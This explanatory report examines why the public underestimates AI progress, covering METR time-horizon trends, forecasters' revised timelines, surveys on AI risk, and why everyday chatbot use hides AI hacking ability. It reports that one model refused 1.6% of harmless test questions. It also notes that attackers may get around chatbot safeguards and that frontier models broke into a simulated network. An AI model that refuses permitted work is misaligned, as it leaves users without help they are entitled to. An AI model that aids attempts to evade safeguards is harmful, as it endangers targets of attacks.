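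Most real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the overall score climb more gradually, and nothing guarantees that the odds will keep doubling. But Todd gives the mistake as one reason his own forecasts were too low. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%.

### A faster trend or a temporary burst?

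Even specialists who know about doubling times have to decide which one to use. Todd says this choice was a big reason his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. By the end of that year he had corrected both this approach and how he read test scores, and he says his forecasts then became more accurate.

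The evidence in 2025 was ambiguous. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt had seen good arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought the horizon to eight hours by August. Companies carried out much larger training runs, but no such jump followed. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster.

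Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the same problem a few months later. On 14 January 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for a faster trend and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At METR's doubling time since 2023, five hours would grow to about 35 in a year, and at the doubling time since 2024, to about 86. Her central guess was close to the slowest of the three trends.

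Within seven weeks she thought 24 hours was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The estimate of 12 hours did not justify such a big change by itself, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from five hours, the slowest trend predicted about 6.5 hours for a model released at that time and the fastest predicted about 9, both inside the interval. Suppose the result was 1.5 times as likely under the fastest trend as under the slowest. A forecaster who had thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability of the fastest from 50% to only 60%.

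Cotra had other evidence. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Both projects were precisely specified and would have taken people weeks or months. Her revision seems reasonable given this evidence, although there were few long tasks and their human completion times were often guesses.

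A forecaster who chooses a value between two possible trends will be wrong whichever one continues, but that does not make her biased. If the trends are equally likely, her forecast will be too low about half the time. She would be making a mistake if her range were too narrow to include both trends.

The speed-up also depends partly on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR enlarged and revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute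 one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The 2023 versions of GPT-4 had time horizons of about three and a half minutes, so AI models crossed this easy stretch over the next two years. That would make progress in those years look faster than it was. The easy stretch cannot explain the rise from one hour to more than five during 2025, because tasks of that length are beyond it.

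### The case for expecting a slowdown

People tend to expect trends to flatten, whether they are rising or falling. This may come from experience, since most exponential growth ends. An epidemic, for example, slows down as it runs out of people to infect. Such growth often follows a logistic curve, which starts out looking exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its growth rate at any moment is

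r × (1 − H/K)

where r is the initial growth rate, H is the current level and K is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 90% as fast as it was at the beginning. If time horizons had a ceiling of 80 hours, the slowdown would be almost invisible at eight hours, especially with measurements as imprecise as METR's. METR has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and warns that tiny differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The data therefore give no support for a slowdown, but they can't rule out one that begins soon.

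There are also more specific reasons to expect a slowdown. Some of the fast progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. AI companies could rapidly increase the computing power they used for it because they started with so little. Raising its share of the computing budget from 1% to 50% is a fiftyfold increase, but after that it can grow little faster than the budget itself.

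Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend does not describe real work. He compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of how the same models would do on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons on METR's tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would predict.

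Part of the difference in level is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and METR found that AI does worse on messier ones. The slower growth is a stronger objection, though four months is a short time to judge a trend. If growth stays slower, people who expected slow progress in real research may prove more accurate than their record on benchmarks suggests.

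But progress could also speed up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

Cotra suggests another way growth could accelerate. A one-hour task is hard to divide between several people, but most projects that take months break up into shorter pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up a project while others did the parts, and together they might keep making progress on projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a long project need to understand more of the whole than a list of tasks can convey.

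A forecaster can reasonably expect a slowdown, but she should treat it as one possibility among several. Her forecast for the move from 1.5 hours to eight hours should be a range that includes both seven months and several years, rather than a confident date in the 2030s.

### How LEAP's panel changed its mind

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Respondents gave a probability for each level, and the Forecasting Research Institute used these to calculate an average. The results for people who answered both times are below.

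| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.39 is equivalent to moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level, for instance from "as important as credit cards" to "as important as electricity". The typical member of the public moved the equivalent of only seven points. The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

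About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, which the averages don't show. All of them had lived through the same nine months of AI progress, so some probably gave a different answer without having learned anything that changed their minds. The public's average change is small enough that it could be this kind of noise.

Someone who had expected the progress of those nine months had no reason to revise their estimate, so a small revision doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn. Also, the scale measures AI's effect on society rather than its capability, so a person could be astonished by AI's hacking ability and still expect society to change slowly. That could be why LEAP's public members hardly revised their estimate, even though a slight majority of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll said AI had progressed faster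 than they expected.

Some forecasters have revised their expectations much more sharply. After METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues brought forward their forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The author with the earliest forecast had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November 2026, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Such speed makes sense if the evidence is strong, but much of the evidence here was one uncertain estimate.

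### A talk at Harvard

Arguments can also change people's expectations. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

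Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 gave a higher probability and six gave a lower one. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

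| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern makes sense if people change their minds when they hear something new, since those who already knew the arguments had less to learn. The table's "experts" are weak evidence because their negative average comes from two people.

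The survey had no control group that answered twice without attending the talk, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked again. Although the answers were anonymous, some people may have given a higher number because the speaker they had just heard wanted them to. The audience was also unusual in that its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors.

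People also became more confident in their estimates. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose by 0.3 overall and by 0.8 among those who had known little about the subject. Changes in probability and confidence tended to go together, which Kestin and Soares take as evidence that people had really changed their beliefs. That may be right, but the new beliefs were not necessarily better calibrated, because an hour's discussion can make a newcomer feel much surer about a question on which specialists disagree widely.

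The survey asked about extinction, not about what AI can do, so some of the audience may have raised their estimate of the danger without changing their view of AI's current abilities.

### Testing ways to correct the error

Experiments outside AI suggest that simple changes in presentation can reduce growth bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people saw charts of a growing epidemic and predicted how it would continue. Their predictions were far too low when the chart used an ordinary scale, but close to correct when it used a logarithmic one. Each step up a logarithmic scale multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so exponential growth looks like a straight line.

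Schonger and Sele instead tested describing growth by its doubling time. This helped with a common mistake, which is to underestimate how much slowing growth reduces the final quantity. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, so halving the speed leaves one-eighth as much rather than half. People who underestimate AI progress may therefore also underestimate how much difference a slowdown in AI development would make.

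Better information about growth can affect what people want governments to do. Lammers and colleagues found that correcting people's beliefs about how fast the coronavirus was spreading increased their support for social distancing. It is less clear how a correction about AI would affect people's views, because faster progress brings benefits as well as dangers.

These experiments used number series and epidemics, so applying their results to AI is an inference. For AI, the evidence about causes comes mainly from forecasters, such as Todd and Cotra, explaining their own mistakes. Todd also attributes his error to expecting a bigger gap than there was between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical insights. These accounts are useful, but they come from specialists looking back and are weak evidence of why the public expects AI to do eight-hour tasks in 2037.

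A randomised experiment could directly test whether growth bias affects people's forecasts about AI. Researchers could show one group METR's past results on an ordinary scale, show a second group the same results on a logarithmic scale, and give a third group only the current figure. A fourth group could watch a strong model do a difficult task. Researchers could then ask everyone when METR's time horizon will reach eight hours, and check whether the demonstration changed forecasts more than the charts did.

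It would also help to ask each person for a doubling time as well as a date. Someone who expects the horizon to double every eight months should expect it to go from 1.5 hours to eight in about 19 months. If she answers 2037, she has made an arithmetic mistake, and a better chart might correct it. If she expects a doubling to take four and a half years, 2037 is consistent with that, and she disagrees with the experts about how fast AI is improving.

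## Why everyday use says little about security capability

Any forecast of AI progress starts from a belief about what AI can do now. Professional forecasters can look up test results, but most people go by the chatbots they have used and what they have heard. They learn little from either about AI's capabilities in hacking or biological weapons, which may be one reason the public expects slower progress than experts do.

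### From the strongest model to the one people use

The public often can't use the strongest models. Anthropic withheld the first version of Claude Mythos from general release, and AI companies' internal models can be much more capable than their public ones. People without access can learn about such models only from the news, and they miss some of it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a spring survey of 1,087 US adults who recorded spoken answers, 13% had not heard of a scandal over sexualised images that the chatbot Grok had created.

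Most of those respondents also knew too little about six leading AI companies to tell them apart, so many would probably struggle to say which model they use. Usage figures often don't specify the model either. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew study in which 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT. In the paper's own August 2025 survey of 960 Americans, 85% had used it, because the sample was unusually familiar with AI. But ChatGPT is an app, not a model, and the people counted as having used it may have asked one question in 2023 or may work with it every day.

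Models perform very differently, even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 sets of four close variants. The table shows how some of the models did. Its last two columns are based on 16 attempts at each set, four per question.

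| Model | Right on a single attempt | Sets with at least one right answer | Sets with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 99.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

OpenAI makes both the first and fourth models in the table. Results also depend on a model's settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash got every answer right in 44.7% of the sets when it had plenty of time to reason, but in only 8% when it had almost none. Two people could therefore use the same model and form very different opinions of it.

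Safeguards hide more of what a model can do. A chatbot will usually refuse a request to break into a network, which reflects the company's rules and not the model's ability. Models occasionally refuse harmless requests too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on these simple questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure, which lowered its share of perfect sets from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting refusals as failures is sensible when measuring how useful a model is, since the user gets no answer, but it could understate how dangerous a model is, because an attacker may find a way around the safeguards.

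Even with full access to the strongest model, someone who only asks it for recipes and help with emails would learn little about its hacking ability. A better model can't improve on a task that a weaker one already does perfectly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), 54.6% of the exam questions had become too easy to tell AI models apart. Someone who uses AI only for easy everyday tasks might notice no difference after switching to a model that can take over a company's network.

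### Easy mistakes and hard successes

Tasks that are easy for a person can be hard for an AI system, and vice versa. People still tend to judge AI the way they would reasonably judge a new colleague, doubting that it can secure a network if it can't count the mugs on a table.

Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions. People did worst on maths and following step-by-step rules (76% right), where the models did best (98%), and did best on questions about pictures (84%), where the models did worst (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the models tended to do worse where people did better (correlation −0.64). People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

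The researchers' choice of questions exaggerates this contrast. They kept only questions that at least one of five AI models had got wrong, which excluded the many easy questions that both people and AI get right, so their results don't show how often AI fails at easy things in general. But *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* used questions written for students and also found that a question's difficulty for AI models was a poor match for its difficulty for people.

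A mistake is weak evidence of how a model will do even on very similar tasks. Each of the 12 best models made mistakes on some sets of four variants. In 61% to 85% of those sets, depending on the model, all the mistakes were on one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. So a person who sees a good chatbot miscount the mugs in one picture can't safely conclude that it would miscount them in the next.

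This unevenness has lasted, although particular weaknesses can disappear quickly. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on visual tasks such as counting faces and shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite being very good at programming. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was getting every answer right in 62.4% of Kelly and colleagues' picture sets, about twice the previous version's 30.5%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 90.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, yet it still made mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Weak visual ability also matters little in hacking, which consists mostly of reading and writing text and code.

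People can't tell what one strong model can do by trying another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 programming tasks set by experts. The scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across the tasks. They differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. An attacker with access to both models can choose the better one for each job.

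### Working once and working every time

Office workers need AI to get things right every time, while an attacker may need it to succeed only once. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

chance of success on every attempt = p^n

An AI system that succeeds at a break-in only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. One that handles 95% of office tasks correctly has only a 36% chance of completing 20 of them without a mistake. An office worker may think the second system unreliable, even though its success rate is far higher than the rate that would be enough for an attacker. The table shows the same contrast for GPT-6 Luna, which found at least one right answer in nearly every set but got every answer right in only about a quarter of them.

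Repeated attempts help an attacker only if he can tell which one worked and the failures don't alert the target. They also can't help with a task the model always gets wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' test, questions that a model always got wrong accounted for about half of the shortfall from perfect reliability, on average.

Mistakes can also remain as common as before while AI improves greatly. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), the 50% time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos, a 240-fold increase, while the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons did not change. A user who keeps giving AI the longest tasks it can sometimes manage will therefore see it fail about as often as before. If she remembers the failures better than the length of the tasks, she may think AI has hardly improved.

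### Pictures of hackers and viruses

People's expectations of an AI-assisted attack also depend on how they think attacks work. Wash (2010) interviewed home computer users for *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* and identified eight mental models, four of viruses and other malicious software and four of hackers. The interviews took place long before AI could hack, so the right-hand column below is an inference from each mental model.

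| Picture | What it suggests about AI-assisted attacks |
|---|---|
| Viruses are bad, but it is unclear what they do | AI will make things worse, but no precaution seems better than another |
| Viruses are faulty programs that people install themselves | Careful downloading will still be enough |
| Viruses cause mischief, such as deleting files | An attack will be obvious because something will stop working |
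| Viruses help criminals steal information | More theft, often with no visible sign |
| Hackers are young people showing off | More vandalism, because it will take less skill |
| Hackers are burglars looking for an opportunity | More break-ins on ordinary people's computers |
| Hackers go after "big fish" | Banks and rich people are in more danger, but nobody else is |
| Hackers are contractors working for criminals | More theft from large databases, but not from home computers |

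Some beliefs about hackers and viruses make expert security advice seem pointless. People who think hackers want only important targets see little reason to secure their own computers, and people who think viruses arrive only when someone installs them may not bother with antivirus software. Wash argues that botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals use to attack others, exploit gaps in these beliefs. A home computer can be worth hijacking for a botnet even if its owner has nothing to steal.

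AI weakens the big-fish picture in particular, because that picture makes most sense when attackers' time is expensive. Suppose an attack on a household has a 10% chance of yielding $1,000, or $100 on average. A criminal would not spend $2,000 of a skilled hacker's time on it, but might well spend $50 on computing, about the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against the simulated network. Someone who holds the big-fish picture could agree with the 73% of Americans who see a high risk of AI-enabled hacking and still not update their own software.

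Having no clear picture of security threats may be worse than having a wrong one. Wash and Rader, in *Too Much Knowledge?*, surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users and found that those with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to report taking precautions. This correlation may not be causal, because people who care little about security may neither form firm beliefs nor take precautions. Wash's interviews can't show how common each picture is, and people's beliefs may have changed since 2010 as ransomware and data breaches became familiar.

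### Knowing how to use something and knowing how it works

People are often surprised by how little they can explain about familiar things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original experiment:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
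2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People gave lower ratings after trying to explain the mechanisms. The illusion was weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, for the plots of films and for procedures such as cooking pasta.

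People can learn to use a chatbot without learning anything about how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse these two kinds of knowledge partly because everyday language uses the same words for both. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a person who uses AI every day may feel that she knows what it could do in a cyberattack, though she has never thought about how an intruder gets in, steals passwords and moves between computers.

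This illusion makes people too sure of whatever they already believe, whether they think AI can't hack a power station or could do so tomorrow, so it doesn't by itself explain why people would underestimate AI. If it affects forecasts, it should make the ranges too narrow rather than the predicted dates too late.

Education doesn't remove the illusion, but may shift it to a person's own field. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their field, but not everyday ones such as how WiFi works. Perhaps they judged their knowledge partly by what they thought a graduate ought to know. An AI researcher could make the same mistake about a new model, and a security specialist about a new kind of attack.

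### What people notice going wrong

Li and colleagues studied which AI failures people think of. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, most of them based on real incidents, and showed each participant one. Half read only how someone was using Waso, for example to find recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and described what might go wrong. The other half also read about a failure, such as a recipe containing nuts, and rated how likely it was.

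Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly described problems that a user could see in the answer. Poor or unsatisfactory output came up in 27.8% of responses and made-up information in 26.7%. Few people mentioned malicious use or how companies collect data. But when participants read a description of a failure, they generally thought it more likely if it came from how people used AI. Everyone who read about students getting Waso to write their essays called this very likely. People seem to know that others misuse AI but don't necessarily think of it unprompted.

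The study is weaker evidence about security than this suggests. In most of the scenarios, participants had to imagine themselves using the chatbot, and few people picture themselves as the criminal. None of the scenarios involved hacking or weapons. The two on malicious use were about students generating conspiracy theories and a writer inventing a fatal train accident. The researchers also left out attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, because these overlapped with other kinds of failure. A scenario about a stolen password or a cloned voice might have made participants think of very different dangers.

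### What specialists miss

Many of the AI professionals in Field's survey were also unfamiliar with safety concepts other than instrumental convergence. The table shows how many had never heard of each concept or had heard only the name.

| Concept | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
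| Instrumental convergence: systems with different goals pursuing the same sub-goals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

In the survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but the abstract describes them as the only ones who had heard of it. Some of the others may have known the idea without the term, since 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation.

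Among the experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI systems off if they misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest. Yet when Field gave respondents a short article to read, their opinions barely changed, whichever article they got. One article may not be enough to change an expert's mind, or lack of knowledge may not be the main reason for the disagreement. The survey could also have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people reached the last part.

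A researcher can know all of these concepts and still misjudge what a particular model can do, because judging this correctly requires testing the model well. A poor test usually makes a model look weaker than it is. Testers may give it vague instructions, too little time to reason or no tools. For example, a model that cannot run code cannot check whether its attack program works, whereas a real attacker would let it run the program and fix the errors.

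Kelly and colleagues measured how reasoning time affects models' scores. On maths and rule-following, Gemini 4 Carbon got every answer right in 97.5% of the sets at a high reasoning setting and 55.1% at a low one. On pictures, the difference was three points. Models respond too differently for testers to correct for this with a standard adjustment. Across all the questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's share of perfect sets fell by at least 18 points at the low setting, while Gemini 4 Neon's did not fall.

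The AI Security Institute openly treats its cyber time horizons as underestimates. Underestimates are more misleading when testers don't realise that their set-up is holding a model back, or when readers forget the test conditions. A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task with those instructions, tools and settings. A better-equipped attacker might succeed with it a week later.

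### When AI sounds better than it is

People can also overrate AI. Most forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. In Li and colleagues' study, 54.8% of participants made only positive comments when explaining their opinion of AI's capabilities, and one participant thought AI was "non biased and fact based".

One reason is that wrong answers often sound as confident as right ones. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model examine the failed answers. By its assessment, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. They didn't examine the correct answers this way, so it is unclear whether doubt is a useful warning sign, even in Anthropic's models.

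Asking a model whether it can do something may not help. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* tested how well models could predict which questions they would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, most scored about 0.55. So a chatbot's claim that it could or couldn't hack a bank is almost no evidence either way.

Getting answers easily can also make people overestimate what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may feel they know whatever they can quickly get from a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. For example, a novice who asks an AI system how to grow a virus could wrongly believe he knows how until the cells he is trying to grow it in die.

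Misplaced trust in AI is itself a security risk. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether 303 people would recognise a security threat while working with an AI agent. Only 2.7% identified it correctly, and experts in the relevant field were more likely than others to fall for it. The researchers blame flawed mental models rather than carelessness, and recommend training with simulated attacks.

The same person can overrate and underrate AI. She may rely on a chatbot's confident legal advice without checking it, yet assume that an AI that can't count mugs could never break into her employer's network.

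## Why the same danger is judged differently

Two people can agree about what an AI system can do and how likely it is to cause harm, yet worry about it to very different degrees, partly because they weigh risks against benefits differently. In the German survey *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, AI academics gave benefits about 3.2 times as much weight as risks in their overall opinions of AI, while the public gave benefits only about twice as much. Seeing more risk therefore lowered the public's opinion of AI more than the experts'.

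People's ratings of risk depend on more than the expected harm. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some dangers frighten people more than equally deadly ones.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power.

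1. Some participants rated each item's risk of death and others rated its benefits. The lowest item scored 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky or beneficial scored 20.
2. Everyone judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be.
3. Everyone rated each risk on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well science understands it, whether skill can prevent harm, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

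Ratings on many of the scales rose and fell together, so two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, could summarize most of the detail. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans. The two factors captured 84% of the variation in the nine scales, and the hazards ranked in much the same order of risk as before.

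That order did not follow the number of deaths. The 2013 participants gave nuclear power a risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill far more people. In a follow-up to the original study, League members estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list, yet they rated it the riskiest. Risk specialists, whose ratings followed deaths closely, ranked it 20th.

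The League members were partly thinking about how many people a hazard could kill in a bad year. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, while another kills nobody for 99 years and 10,000 people in the hundredth. Both kill 100 people a year on average, but a person can know that and still fear the second more. Fear of a bad year can't be the whole explanation, because most of the 30 items could never kill many people at once.

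Unfamiliarity works less simply than dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber's results fit the formula

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.36 × dread − 4.48 × unfamiliarity

where zero is the average on each factor. Dread raised perceived risk, but unfamiliarity lowered it. A hazard two points above average on both comes out at 35, about the same as an average hazard. One that is equally dreaded but two points more familiar than average comes out at 53. In the 1978 study, newness had almost no relationship with perceived risk.

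The formula accounts for about 60% of the differences between hazards' average ratings. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* objects that this kind of model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, and that novelty matters little. Both can be right, because averaging removes the differences between individuals. The two factors may explain why people worry more about nuclear power than about bicycles, but not why one person worries more about nuclear power than her neighbour does.

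### Where AI dangers fall

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, used similar scales to study seven digital hazards. They surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology (IT). The table shows four of the hazards, scored from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
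| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |

The workers dreaded generative AI about as much as phishing and found it the least familiar of the seven hazards, but they rated it the second least risky, after internet browsing. Those who dreaded AI more also thought it riskier (correlation 0.47), but finding it unfamiliar was almost unrelated to thinking it risky (−0.05). The questionnaire defined generative AI as a technology that creates text, images and video, so these ratings are not about AI that hacks.

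An AI-assisted cyberattack would probably rank near ordinary cybercrime on both factors, because a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. This is an inference, and an attack that shut down hospitals would surely cause more dread. *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour* (van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 436 British and American students, found that dread, control and catastrophic potential all helped to predict how risky an internet hazard seemed.

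An AI-assisted epidemic would probably score high on both factors. *Factors influencing risk perception during Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEIC)* predicts high scores for any outbreak that the World Health Organization declares an international emergency, since the infection is invisible, its origin may be unclear and there may be no cure at first. Knowing that someone had deliberately made the virus with AI's help would presumably add to the dread. But the two factors fit diseases less well than they fit the original 30 hazards. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that the nine scales did not always form these two factors for COVID-19 and mpox, and *Credible Threat* found only partial support for them in a study of coronavirus and climate change.

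Loss of control over AI should be near the extreme on both dread and unfamiliarity, though this too is an inference. It is uncontrollable by definition, nobody would have volunteered for it, it could be catastrophic and it has no precedent. Yet in a survey of almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that more people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue", and human misuse also came first in other polls. If dread and unfamiliarity both increased worry, people should worry most about loss of control. One explanation is that unfamiliarity cancels out some of the dread, as in the 2013 formula. Another is that people think crime is more likely.

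Fear of misuse may also make people more worried about other dangers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that US voters rated misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, as more likely and relatively more damaging than AI experts did. Voters who thought misuse was likely also tended to expect political and economic harm, and those who expected such harm tended to expect catastrophe. Experts treated these risks as more separate.

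### Vivid cases

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In the 1978 study, students and League members estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimated deaths from quiet ones such as diabetes.

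Films have given people examples of AI disasters that never happened. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She could not remember a feature film about a sinister smartphone. People have no comparable image of an intrusion into a water company's network, so they might underestimate that risk until such an intrusion makes the news.

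In *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a study of 1,800 people, reminding participants of generative AI's role in political content made them more sensitive to its risks, especially those who knew less about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* compared people who read headlines about AI threatening humanity with people who read headlines about its present harms, headlines about its benefits, or no headlines. The headlines about threats to humanity did not draw attention away from present harms.

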